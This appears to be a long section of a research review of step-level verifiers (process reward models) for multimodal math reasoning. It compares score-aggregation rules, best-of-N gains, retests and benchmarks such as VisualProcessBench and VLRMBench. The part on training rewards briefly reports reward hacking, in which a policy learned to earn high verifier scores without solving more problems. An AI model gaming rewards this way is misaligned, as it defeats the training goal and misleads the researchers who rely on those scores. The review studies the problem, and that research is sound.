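Suppose a policy writes two six-step solutions. Solution A misreads the image in one step, which is not the last. The verifier gives that step 0.3 and the other five 0.95. It gives every step of solution B 0.8. The table compares the two solutions under several rules, and also shows what happens if the verifier misses the misreading and gives that step 0.95 too.

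| Rule | A, misreading scored 0.3 | B | A, misreading scored 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

When the verifier detects the misreading, the rule for combining step scores determines which solution ranks higher. A has the higher mean because its five good steps outweigh the bad one, and a single misreading lowers the mean less in a longer solution. B has a much higher minimum and a slightly higher geometric mean, which here is the sixth root of the product. The product ranks solutions of equal length in the same order as the geometric mean, but otherwise it favours shorter ones because each extra step multiplies the result by a number below 1.

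In tests, the mean did slightly better than the minimum, even though the minimum looks safer for visual errors. Using VisualPRM, Wang and colleagues got an average accuracy of 41.1% with the mean, 40.4% with the minimum and 35.9% with the maximum. They found that most solutions have a step near the beginning that scores close to 1, which makes the maximum nearly useless for telling solutions apart. They think the mean works well because it uses several scores rather than one. The minimum is also vulnerable to false alarms such as VisualPRM's first-step bias, since a single low score can cause a correct solution to be rejected.

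VisualPRM's training may also make the mean safer than it looks in the table. Its training labels tend to mark the steps after a misreading as incorrect too. If the three steps after the misreading in A also got 0.3, A's mean would fall to 0.52 and B would win. The mean is riskier with a verifier that judges each step on its own, because valid arithmetic on a false premise still scores high. Liu and colleagues cite similar evidence from text that the best rule may depend on the verifier.

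Zhang and colleagues combine two rules. They discard every solution in which GM-PRM rejects a step, unless that would leave none, and then pick the remaining solution with the highest mean. With a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.8, this would eliminate A and choose B. They also found that the mean worked slightly better than the minimum. However, they compared the two only on solutions where the verifier had accepted every step, so the result does not apply to solutions with a step that scores 0.3.

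In the last column of the table, where the verifier misses the misreading, A beats B under every rule. A more elaborate rule could give extra weight to the steps that describe the image. This would help B when the misreading scores 0.3, but it would change nothing at 0.95, because the misread step then scores the same as an accurate one. A rule that uses only the scores must give the same result to any two solutions with the same scores, even if one reads the bar as 50 and the other reads it as 60.

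## What best-of-N selection and guided search gain

VisualPRM improved every policy that Wang and colleagues tested it on. The table gives each policy's average accuracy over seven benchmarks, first with a single solution and then with best-of-8, where VisualPRM selects the solution with the highest mean step score. Five of the benchmarks contain mathematics problems with images, MMMU has university-level questions from many subjects, and LogicVista tests logical reasoning with figures.

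| Policy | One solution | Best of 8 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 (8B) | 29.5% | 37.5% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 45.1% | 3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 41.2% | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9% | 45.8% | 8.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4% | 50.7% | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0% | 51.9% | 5.9 |

Picking one of the eight solutions at random gave InternVL2.5-8B an accuracy of 33.0%, almost the same as generating only one, so its gain comes from VisualPRM's choice. The verifier's training matters too. When Wang and colleagues had InternVL2.5-8B judge its own solutions without training it as a verifier, accuracy rose only to 33.2%. The 78B model did little better as a judge, with 34.2%. Both models gave most solutions similar scores.

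Much of the gain doesn't require a verifier, though. The group also tried majority vote and an outcome reward model. They trained the outcome model on nearly the same data, but merged each solution into one step and gave it one label.

| Policy and method | 8 solutions | 32 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, majority vote | 38.8% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, outcome model | 39.7% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
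| InternVL2.5-8B, VisualPRM | 41.2% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, majority vote | 33.2% | 34.5% | 35.5% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, outcome model | 35.8% | 37.0% | 38.2% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, VisualPRM | 37.5% | 39.9% | 40.4% |

With eight solutions, majority vote accounts for 6.0 points of InternVL2.5-8B's 8.4-point gain. VisualPRM adds the other 2.4 points, and it beats majority vote by 4.3 points for MiniCPM-V2.6. It also beats the outcome model everywhere in the table, so step labels seem to help even when only the final answer counts. But VisualPRM did worse than majority vote on DynaMath, a mathematics benchmark, where InternVL2.5-8B reached 22.6% by majority vote over 128 solutions and 19.4% with VisualPRM.

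With the process reward model, going from 8 to 128 solutions adds just under three points for sixteen times as much sampling. With the outcome model, InternVL2.5-8B gains nothing from the extra samples. More samples bring more right solutions but also more wrong ones, and a single wrong solution with a very high score can be chosen over all the right ones. An average of several step scores is probably harder to inflate by accident than one overall score.

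Wang and colleagues don't report pass@N, so it isn't clear how many of the questions VisualPRM got wrong had a correct solution among the samples.

### Retests of VisualPRM

Two other groups have run VisualPRM, and both found smaller gains. Chen and colleagues measured a gain of 6.1 points for InternVL2.5-8B over six of the seven benchmarks, compared with 8.4 in the original results for the same six.

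Ong and colleagues tested VisualPRM with four policies, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the original study also used. For that policy, they found smaller gains from averaging step scores than the original study did. The gain was 2.1 points rather than 3.6 on MMMU, 1.5 rather than 5.9 on MathVision, and 0.3 rather than 2.5 on MathVista.

The group reports that VisualPRM lowered accuracy on MathVista by one to two points. This is true when VisualPRM scores each solution as a whole, which lowered the four policies' accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points. With averaged step scores, as in the original study, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.3.

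VisualPRM selected answers less accurately than majority vote on MathVista. Majority vote improved accuracy there, so even no change with VisualPRM is a poor result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 73.2% with majority vote and 68.1% with VisualPRM's averaged scores. The figures were 61.6% and 57.8% for Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, and 63.8% and 61.8% for Gemma3-27B.

The results on MMMU are harder to interpret. Selecting solutions by VisualPRM's averaged scores lowered the accuracy of three of the four policies by 0.5 to 3.6 points compared with their unaided accuracy. But majority vote, which uses no verifier, also lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy from 57.7% to 55.7%. The sampled solutions may have been worse than the single baseline answers, in which case even a good choice among them could score below the baseline.

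VisualPRM did much better on visual puzzles, although its training data had none. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 46.2% to 62.9% on PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract patterns. Ong and colleagues, whose own verifiers also produced large gains on puzzles, think such gains show that verifiers bring out reasoning ability that does not show in a single answer. However, majority voting raised Gemma3-27B from 50.8% to 69.8% on the same puzzles, and neither of their verifiers got above 67.6% by scoring whole solutions. Most of that ability therefore seems to emerge when the policy gets several tries.

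VisualPRM may have done worse in the second study because of the form of the solutions. Ong and colleagues prompted the policies to describe the image first and then reason from the description, while VisualPRM was trained on solutions that don't separate the two steps. Those training solutions also came only from InternVL2.5 models, so VisualPRM may be best at detecting the mistakes typical of those models. But it helped MiniCPM-V2.6 about as much as it helped them, so this can't be the whole explanation.

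### VRPRM and the missing ceiling

Chen and colleagues report gains for VRPRM, their generative verifier, that are more than three times as large as VisualPRM's. Over six benchmarks, best-of-8 selection with VRPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B from 36.9% to 58.7%, the 26B model from 40.6% to 64.0%, and the 38B model from 48.9% to 72.0%. VisualPRM added between 3.8 and 6.4 points in the same tests. On LogicVista, VRPRM raised the 8B model from 35.1% to 72.9%.

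The ceiling for these figures is pass@8 for the same policy. Chen and colleagues plot pass@N for four of the benchmarks but don't print the values. The nearest substitute is the pass@8 of InternVL3-8B, a later model in the same family. *VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model solves 57.6% of MathVista with one solution and has a pass@8 of 80.5%. In VRPRM's tests, InternVL2.5-8B solves 58.7% with one solution and 78.7% when VRPRM chooses among eight.

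If InternVL2.5-8B's ceiling were also 80.5%, VRPRM would have picked a correct solution for 98% of the questions that had one. The true ceiling could be higher, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a weaker policy, has a pass@8 of 82.8% on MathVista. With that ceiling, the share would be 95%. VRPRM's result is therefore possible, but it would require almost perfect selection on this benchmark, which is surprising for a verifier whose macro-F1 on individual steps is only 69.2, seven points above VisualPRM's.

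It could still be true, because choosing a solution and judging its steps are different tasks. VRPRM starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which is newer than the policy models and reasons at length before it answers. If VRPRM can solve a question itself, its written analysis will contain the answer, and it can give a high score to any solution that reaches the same answer. It would then choose well even if it misjudged many of the steps.

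Chen and colleagues don't report how accurately Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answers the questions on its own, which would be a useful comparison. If its accuracy were near or above 58.7%, VRPRM's gain would mostly show that a stronger model can grade a weaker one, and it would be simpler to ask the stronger model directly.

The answer key probably doesn't explain the 21.8-point gain, because VRPRM has the key only during training. The gain should still count as provisional until someone publishes pass@8 or repeats the experiment.

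### How a verifier can gain without looking

VisualPRM also improves results on problems without images. It raised InternVL2.5-8B from 56.8% to 66.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 29.3% to 34.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The 9.4-point gain on MATH-500 is larger than the model's average gain of 8.4 points on the benchmarks with images. A verifier can evidently produce a gain this large by checking only the written reasoning, and it might do the same when there is an image it should check.

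A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows that it could. Suppose a solution reads the image correctly with probability a and, independently, reasons correctly with probability b, and that its final answer is right only if it does both. One solution is then right with probability ab.

Now take a verifier that judges the logic perfectly but ignores the image. It finds a solution with sound logic unless all N have faulty logic, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ. It has no way of telling whether this solution also reads the image correctly, so that probability is still a. The accuracy of best-of-N is therefore

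a(1 − (1 − b)ᴺ).

A verifier that judges both perfectly needs only one solution that is right in both respects, so it reaches

1 − (1 − ab)ᴺ,

which is also pass@N in this model. The table uses a = 0.6 and b = 0.5.

| Solutions N | Verifier that sees only logic | Verifier that sees both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 51% |
| 4 | 56% | 76% |
| 8 | 60% | 94% |
| 128 | 60% | over 99.9% |

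With eight solutions to choose from, the verifier that ignores the image raises the policy's accuracy from 30% to 60%. Readers who saw only that gain would call it a success and have no reason to suspect that the verifier never used the image. Comparing the 60% with the 94% ceiling would give them a reason, which is partly why the missing pass@N figures matter.

A verifier that ignores the image also limits the gain from sampling more solutions, because accuracy can't rise above *a*. VisualPRM's accuracy curve flattens between 8 and 128 solutions, but this doesn't show whether it ignores the image, because the curve would also flatten for a verifier that uses the image and makes ordinary mistakes.

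The contrast between the two verifiers depends on the samples making different mistakes about the image. Suppose instead that the policy reads the image correctly in all eight solutions on 60% of questions and misreads it the same way in all eight on the other 40%. The verifier that checks only logic still reaches 60%. The one that also checks how the image was read now reaches 60% too, because the other questions have no correct solution to choose, which also limits pass@8 to 60%.

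In an intermediate case, the policy always misreads a fifth of the images and reads each of the others correctly three times out of four, so a still averages 0.6. The verifier that sees both reaches 78%. The more the samples share their misreadings, the less a verifier gains from checking the image, and the harder it is to tell from best-of-N results whether it does. If all misreadings are shared, a verifier can reach the ceiling without using the image.

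Real policies are probably somewhere in between, since Guo and colleagues found that different models often fail on a question for the same reason. More random sampling could produce some solutions that avoid a shared misreading, but it also makes each solution worse. Wang and colleagues' best result for InternVL2.5-8B was 41.1%, at a temperature of 0.7. The result fell to 40.5% at 0.3, where the solutions are more alike, and to 38.6% at 1.3, where they are more random.

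A high pass@8 doesn't prove that the misreadings differ between samples. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. Some of the gap between a verifier's accuracy and pass@8 therefore comes from solutions that were right by luck, which a good step verifier should reject.

The independence assumption can also fail, since a cluttered diagram may lead to both misreadings and bad inferences. A misreading can also leave traces in the text, for example if a solution says that the chart's axis ends at 55 and then reads a bar as 60. A verifier that checked only the logic would catch that contradiction and so do better than the formula predicts. Some evidence suggests that real verifiers benefit from learning about perception, since Ong and colleagues' verifiers were worse at selecting solutions when the training data left out perception errors.

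### Searching step by step or scoring whole solutions

A verifier can also guide the policy as it writes, instead of only choosing among finished solutions. In guided greedy search, the policy proposes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores them, and the policy continues from the best one. Ong and colleagues compared this with two ways of choosing among finished solutions. One averages the step scores, and the other scores the whole solution as if it were a single step.

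The experiments used two verifiers trained on VL-PRM300K, with three billion and seven billion parameters. The table gives accuracy averaged over MMMU, MathVista and two sets of visual puzzles, PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA, with the smaller verifier's result first.

| Policy | Unaided | Greedy search | Averaged step scores | Whole-solution score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2% | 51.3% / 51.7% | 52.7% / 51.0% | 54.2% / 54.6% | 53.5% |
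| Gemma3-12B | 47.7% | 51.9% / 52.1% | 52.2% / 52.7% | 54.5% / 55.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3% | 56.9% / 58.9% | 57.7% / 57.5% | 59.7% / 59.6% | 59.7% |

Ong and colleagues conclude that greedy search is consistently the worst of the three methods. Their averages mostly support this, but with the larger verifier, averaging step scores did worse than greedy search for two of the three policies. In 7 of the 24 combinations of policy, verifier and benchmark, greedy search made the policy less accurate than it was unaided. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 29.9% to about 28% with either verifier.

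Greedy search can't undo a choice. Suppose the policy proposes eight versions of step 2 for the chart with two bars, and three of them have the correct value for the second bar, 50. If the verifier gives its highest score to a version with the value 60, the search discards all three correct versions, and every later candidate builds on the 60. Best-of-N selection would instead compare eight finished solutions, so any with the correct value would still be available at the end.

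Greedy search also requires the verifier to score each step before seeing what follows from it. When step 2 only states the height of a bar, there is little logic to check, so the score has to depend on the image. A finished solution can contain other evidence of an error, such as an implausible result or a contradiction between two steps. Greedy search should therefore be especially risky with a verifier that reads images poorly, though Ong and colleagues did not test that. When they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge its own steps without verifier training, greedy search lowered its accuracy by one to three points on all four benchmarks.

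Scoring the whole solution worked best for every policy, even though the verifiers were trained to judge single steps. Ong and colleagues suggest that having the full context makes the score more reliable. They also found that averaging scores tended to result in accepting wrong solutions. When it scores a whole solution, the step verifier in effect acts as an outcome reward model, and its score no longer indicates which step is wrong. A gain from whole-solution scoring is therefore weak evidence that the verifier can find a misreading in a particular step.

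The result may not apply to other verifiers. When the same group tested VisualPRM, averaged step scores did about one point better than whole-solution scores for three of the four policies. The better method seems to depend on the training data, so both are worth testing for each new verifier.

Majority vote was a strong competitor here too, beating greedy search and averaged step scores for all three policies and matching whole-solution scoring for Gemma3-27B. The verifiers had a clearer advantage with the smaller policies, beating the vote by 0.7 to 2.7 points. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still did best on MathVista with majority vote, scoring 73.2%, compared with 71.0% using the larger verifier's whole-solution scores.

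### Choosing with the policy's own signals

Voting gives careful and careless solutions equal weight. Usman and colleagues try to improve on this without training a verifier, by using two of the policy's internal signals.

The first signal is confidence. At each point in a solution, the policy assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Confidence is high when these probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. Its measure is D(U ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution U over all tokens and the policy's distribution p. The second signal is visual engagement, the share of the policy's attention that goes to the image rather than to the question or the text it has already written.

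VisConf rescales the confidence values to lie between 0 and 1, averages each signal over the solution, and multiplies the two averages. It then ranks the N solutions by this product and gives each a vote that depends on its rank r:

w = (N − r) / (N − 1).

The top-ranked solution gets a full vote, the bottom-ranked gets none, and votes fall in equal steps between them. Suppose five of eight solutions to the chart question give the answer 50% and three give the correct answer, 25%. If the three correct solutions rank first, second and third, they get 2.57 votes to the other five's 1.43, so 25% wins. If they rank second, fourth and sixth, they lose by 1.71 to 2.29.

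Usman and colleagues tested three small policies on three benchmarks, with 8, 16 and 32 solutions per question. On average, a single solution was correct 50.8% of the time, majority vote 55.4%, and the weighted vote 56.4%. The gain of about one point over majority vote is small but statistically reliable (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.2 points). This gain is smaller than the 2.4 points VisualPRM added to the vote for InternVL2.5-8B, but the policies and benchmarks differ, and Usman and colleagues did not include a trained verifier.

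The signals are weak and are useful mainly for adjusting a majority vote that is already close. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a right solution scored higher than a wrong solution to the same question only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Picking the highest-scoring solution gave an average of 53.8% over the three policies, worse than majority vote.

With 32 solutions per question from InternVL3-8B, the weighted vote correctly answered 110 questions that majority vote got wrong, but missed 53 that majority vote got right. It corrected only six of the 521 questions where just one to four of the solutions were right. So when nearly every solution shares a misreading, the weighted vote almost always fails to correct it.

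Attention to the image also doesn't guarantee that a policy reads it correctly. One question was whether a picture showed fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. The right answer, no, had 17 of the 32 votes, but VisConf ranked the other solutions higher and reversed the result. VisConf measures how much the policy relied on the image, whereas a step verifier should test whether the policy's statements about the image are true.

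### Step scores as training rewards

All these methods leave the policy unchanged, but step scores can also serve as rewards in training, so that the policy writes better solutions. Luo, Zheng and colleagues tried this with URSA, a family of models for mathematics with images, in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025). They found that using step scores directly as the reward led to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to earn high scores without solving more problems.

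Their alternative bases the reward on the final answer and uses the step scores only to reduce it. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns less if the scores drop sharply somewhere in the solution. This worked better than GRPO with rewards for final answers alone.

Giving no reward to solutions with wrong final answers limits the damage from a verifier that misses visual errors. In best-of-N, a high score for the solution that misreads the bar as 60 leads to one wrong answer. Used as a training reward, the same score would make the policy produce more solutions like it. Under URSA's rule, that solution gets no reward, whatever score step 2 gets, because its final answer of 50% is wrong. But if the question is only whether the quantity grew, the misread solution gives the right answer and gets the full reward unless the verifier detects that the bar stands at 50.

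## Benchmarks for judging individual steps

Best-of-N accuracy only indirectly measures how well a verifier judges individual steps. A more direct test is to compare its judgments with human labels for the same steps. Wang and colleagues published VisualProcessBench, a set of human-labelled steps, for this purpose along with VisualPRM. The macro-F1 scores in the earlier sections come from VisualProcessBench.

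### How people labelled the steps

VisualProcessBench has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 steps, an average of 9.4 per solution. The questions come from five existing benchmarks: 1,026 from MathVerse, 712 from MathVision, 570 from DynaMath, 291 from WeMath and 267 from MMMU. At least nine in ten are therefore mathematics problems. GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and QvQ-72B-Preview each wrote between 825 and 870 of the solutions, and InternVL2.5-78B wrote the other 306, so the errors are ones the models made themselves.

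The annotators saw the image, the question, the right answer and the solution, and marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. Neutral steps contain no reasoning and add no information. Earlier text benchmarks asked only for the first wrong step, but here a judge has to find every wrong step. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because recent models sometimes notice an error and fix it, so the steps after the first error can be correct.

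In one example, the question asks for the largest sum of two numbers made from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The solution chooses 54 and 32, adds them, and answers 86, although 52 + 43 would give 95. The annotators marked the choice of numbers and the final answer as incorrect, but the addition as correct. Monte Carlo labelling would almost certainly have marked the addition as incorrect too, so VisualPRM is tested on a different definition of an incorrect step from the one it was trained on.

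The annotators all had at least a university degree and could skip questions they didn't understand. Each labelled about 690 steps per day, or roughly one every 40 seconds in an eight-hour day. To check their work, Wang and colleagues split the data into ten parts, reviewed about 10% of the solutions in each (roughly 30), and sent a part back if they found errors. If 2% of the solutions in a part had a wrong label, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them 55% of the time.

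When Kuang and colleagues inspected steps on which VisualPRM disagreed with the human annotators, they set aside some because the human label was wrong. Wrong labels are probably more common among these disagreements than elsewhere, so this doesn't show how common they are overall.

The labels also don't record why a step is wrong. In the chart example, the step that misreads the bar as 60 and the step that divides by the wrong year's figure would both count as incorrect. *Grounding the Score* reports that misinterpreting the image is the main cause of wrong steps in VisualProcessBench, but finding this required sorting the errors separately.

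### What a macro-F1 score means

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. For incorrect steps, precision P is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall R is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if P and R are both high.

Wang and colleagues leave out the neutral steps, so 16,585 correct and 7,691 incorrect steps remain. A judge that labels every step correct is right 68.3% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 40.6 because its F1 for incorrect steps is zero. The table gives the expected scores for several ways of guessing.

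| Way of guessing | F1 for correct steps | F1 for incorrect steps | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 81.2 | 0 | 40.6 |
| Calls every step incorrect | 0 | 48.1 | 24.1 |
| Flips a fair coin | 57.7 | 38.8 | 48.3 |
| Calls a random 68.3% of steps correct | 68.3 | 31.7 | 50.0 |

The last row is the best that random guessing can do, and it matches the 50.0 that Wang and colleagues give for random guessing.

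InternVL2.5-8B, used as a judge without verifier training, scores 48.0, which is no better than chance. Its F1 is 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for incorrect ones. These figures imply that it rejects about 3,100 steps and that a third of those are incorrect, compared with 32% if it had rejected steps at random.

### Scores and retests

Kuang and colleagues tested more judges on VisualProcessBench for their study of TIM-PRM, and *Grounding the Score* did the same for its study of a method called EVPV. The table gives overall macro-F1 and omits figures that one study copied from another.

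| Judge | Original study | TIM-PRM study | EVPV study |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 | | |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.6 | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | | 57.2 |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | 55.9 | |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 62.3 | | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | | 61.1 | |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | | | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 67.1 |

Only VisualPRM was trained as a verifier. The others are general models prompted to judge each step, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Two trained verifiers, EVPV-PRM (67.5) and VRPRM (69.2), have scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

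Even a judge with scores like these can make many mistakes. One that caught half of the incorrect steps and rejected one in six of the correct ones would score about 67.

VisualPRM's drop from 62.0 to 55.9 may come partly from the neutral steps, which Kuang and colleagues count as correct. Annotators may well have marked opening steps that only restate the question as neutral, in which case VisualPRM's first-step bias would lower its score only under the new rule. But the neutral steps can't easily explain the whole drop. Rejecting half of the 2,674 neutral steps would lower a score of 62 to about 59 or 60, and VisualPRM would have to reject nearly all of them to fall to 56. The cut-off between correct and incorrect could also differ. The original result seems reproducible, since the retest by Chen and colleagues came within 0.2 points of it.

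GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B also scored three or four points lower in the EVPV study than in the original one, perhaps because the prompts differed. A lead of a few points is therefore not good evidence that one model is the better judge when the two scores come from different papers, as with Qwen3-VL-8B's 61.1 and Qwen3-VL-235B's 58.5.

Finding the first incorrect step is much harder. Kuang and colleagues report F1 scores of 9.9 for VisualPRM and 17.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B on this task. A judge has to accept every step before the first error and then reject the error itself. If the first error is in step 4, a judge that catches half of all errors and rejects one in six correct steps will succeed only 29% of the time. VisualPRM's tendency to reject opening steps must lower its score, since wrongly rejecting step 1 is enough to fail.

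A judge can also get a good macro-F1 without using the image. Suppose half of the incorrect steps are misreadings of the image and the other half are reasoning errors. A judge that sees only the text catches 80% of the reasoning errors and none of the misreadings, and it wrongly rejects 10% of the correct steps. Its macro-F1 would be 66, higher than the scores of VisualPRM and GPT-4o. A judge with the same rate of wrong rejections that caught 80% of the misreadings and none of the reasoning errors would get the same score.

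Step scores may still help predict which verifier will choose solutions well. Wang and colleagues tested two untrained InternVL2.5 models and three versions of their own verifier on both judging steps and choosing solutions, and a higher macro-F1 always came with a higher best-of-8 accuracy. But the comparison covers only five models from one study, and Liu and colleagues warn that judging accuracy may not match performance in best-of-N selection or search.

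### Three other benchmarks

Three other groups published benchmarks for vision-language verifiers in 2025. *VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a verifier picks a solution with the right answer. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mostly insert errors into correct solutions and test whether a judge finds them.

| Benchmark | Task | Size | Origin of the errors | Separates visual errors? |
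|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProcessBench | Find every incorrect step | 2,866 solutions | Models' own mistakes | No |
| ViLBench | Choose a solution | 600 questions | Models' own mistakes | No |
| MPBench | Judge steps, choose a solution, choose the next step | 9,745 items | Inserted by GPT-4o, except when choosing a solution | No |
| VLRMBench | Twelve tasks, eight of which involve judging steps | 12,634 questions | Inserted | Yes, in four tasks |

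### Choosing solutions in ViLBench

ViLBench contains 600 questions from five existing benchmarks and has no step labels. To select the questions, Tu and colleagues had six open models score GPT-4o's solutions both step by step and as a whole, then kept questions on which scoring the steps worked better.

This selection favours step scoring. Three of the six models later served as judges on the benchmark. When they chose among GPT-4o's solutions, step scoring beat whole-solution scoring 31.1% to 28.1%. With solutions from three other policies, the advantage was between zero and 0.9 points. Most of the three-point gain therefore seems to come from the question selection.

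Tu and colleagues also trained a small verifier, ViLPRM. Its choices were right 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 30.2% for the same model without the training, a difference of about eight questions out of 600.

Their tests on MathVerse, which they ran before building the benchmark, are more relevant to visual errors. Seven untrained judges chose among GPT-4o's solutions. Step scoring raised accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% on questions that depend mostly on the text, but lowered it from 51.0% to 48.9% on questions that depend mostly on the image. Whole-solution scoring gave nearly the same results.

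Tu and colleagues conclude that current models are better at criticizing text. This is plausible, but the baseline is a single answer that GPT-4o wrote by always taking the most likely next token, while the judges chose among randomly sampled solutions. If random sampling hurts accuracy more on visual questions, the judges would have started with worse candidates on those questions. The accuracy of a random choice among the same solutions would show whether this happened.

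### Inserted errors in MPBench

MPBench uses questions about science, common sense and mathematics from M3CoT, a dataset with step-by-step solutions. In 3,703 items, a judge has to find the first wrong step or all wrong steps in a solution that GPT-4o has altered. Another 2,468 items contain five solutions, four sampled from models and one from M3CoT. In the remaining 3,574, a judge has to choose the better of two next steps before seeing the rest of the solution.

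GPT-4o did best overall, scoring 62.8 for judging steps (random guessing would score 29.6), 73.7 for choosing solutions (40.9) and 77.1 for choosing the next step (25.0). Mathematics was harder than the other subjects. GPT-4o's score for judging steps was 63.1 in science but 46.3 in mathematics, though only 322 of the step items are mathematical.

The step task is easier than real verification because the judge also receives the right answer. The altered text can also reveal the error without the picture, as it does in two examples. One, from the test prompt, is a question about the purpose of a roped-off area in a museum. All the steps support the conclusion that it displays artwork, except one that describes the lights as suitable for business meetings. The other is a question about what three objects have in common, and its last step includes a statement that the steps now contradict the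 answer.

Errors that a model makes on its own are usually harder to spot than inserted ones. If someone changed 50 to 60 in step 2 of a correct solution to the chart question, step 3 would still calculate 50 − 40 = 10, and the mismatch would be visible in the text. A model that misreads the bar as 60 then calculates 60 − 40 = 20. Xu and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-pro flag errors that seemed too easy and removed some of them, which may have eliminated the most obvious cases.

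### Visual and numerical errors in VLRMBench

VLRMBench is the only one of the four benchmarks with separate tasks for visual errors. Ruan and colleagues began with questions that a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, got wrong both with and without the image. They kept 1,000 solutions by QVQ-72B-Preview that reached the right answer, and three volunteers with PhDs corrected any remaining mistakes. The researchers then inserted different kinds of errors for different tasks.

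Its score for judging steps weights the F1 for each class by the other class's share of the steps, so the rarer class counts for more than it would in macro-F1. The table gives the scores of three judges on six of the eight step tasks.

| Inserted error | Items | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude-3.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of any kind | 998 | 36.6 | 72.8 | 70.8 |
| Numbers and symbols | 659 | 36.5 | 72.4 | 63.4 |
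| Invented or overlooked objects | 946 | 21.9 | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Wrong colour, size or shape | 944 | 21.2 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| Wrong spatial relation | 126 | 15.1 | 37.9 | 40.8 |
| Details from the wrong image | 58 | 24.1 | 63.3 | 65.7 |

All three judges did worst on errors in spatial relations, such as a claim that an object is at the bottom of the picture when it is at the top. GPT-4o also did worst on these, scoring 48.2 compared with 73.7 for errors of any kind. The last two rows are based on few items, especially the last one.

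Differences between rows may also come from the scoring rule. A judge that catches 80% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones gets a weighted score of 82 if 30% of the steps are wrong, but 63 if only 10% are. A task with fewer inserted errors per solution gives lower scores even if its errors are no harder to find, which could explain part of the gap for spatial relations.

A seventh task adds words such as "definitely" to the incorrect steps from the first row. This lowered Claude-3.5-Sonnet's score from 70.8 to 65.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 72.8 to 70.4. The added words give no information about the image, so at least some of the models' verdicts depend on how a step is worded.

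Comparisons within a row are safer because the judges see the same items. Qwen2.5-VL-72B beats Claude-3.5-Sonnet by nine points on numbers and symbols but trails it by about three on colour, size and shape. The share of wrong steps can't easily explain this reversal, so finding numerical slips and finding visual ones seem to be at least partly separate skills. However, a judge could find some errors in the visual tasks without looking at the image. If a solution calls a car red in one step and blue in the next, the text alone shows that something is wrong. Running the same judges without the images would show how many of these errors they can find from the text.

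## How often verifiers catch perception errors

Calculating a verifier's miss rate for perception errors requires knowing how many misreadings it checked and how many it accepted. The closest tests rarely report both numbers, and they cover different verifiers and different kinds of images.

### What VisualPRM gets wrong

Kuang and colleagues randomly selected 50 VisualProcessBench cases in which VisualPRM had misjudged at least one step, and worked out by hand what had gone wrong. After they excluded faulty human labels, 57 misjudged steps remained.

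| What VisualPRM did | Steps | Type of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a false description of the image | 20 | Missed error |
| Accepted a wrong fact or formula | 8 | Missed error |
| Gave a low score to a valid first step | 19 | False alarm |
| Gave a low score to a valid last step | 6 | False alarm |
| Other | 4 | Not stated |

Perception errors make up 35% of all mistakes but 71% of the 28 known missed errors. Missed errors have no category for bad inferences or arithmetic slips, so at most the four steps labelled "other" can be either of these. This is the expected pattern for a verifier that checks the written logic fairly well and the image poorly.

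The 71% is the share of missed errors that were perception errors, so it doesn't show how often verifiers miss perception errors. If 71% of all the wrong steps in VisualProcessBench were perception errors, a verifier equally bad at catching every kind of error would produce the same figure. Perception errors do make up a large share of the benchmark's wrong steps. *Grounding the Score* used Gemini-2.5-Pro to sort every incorrect step into visual misinterpretation, logical error, calculation error, knowledge error or incompleteness, with human annotators reviewing a subset, and found that visual misinterpretation was the largest group.

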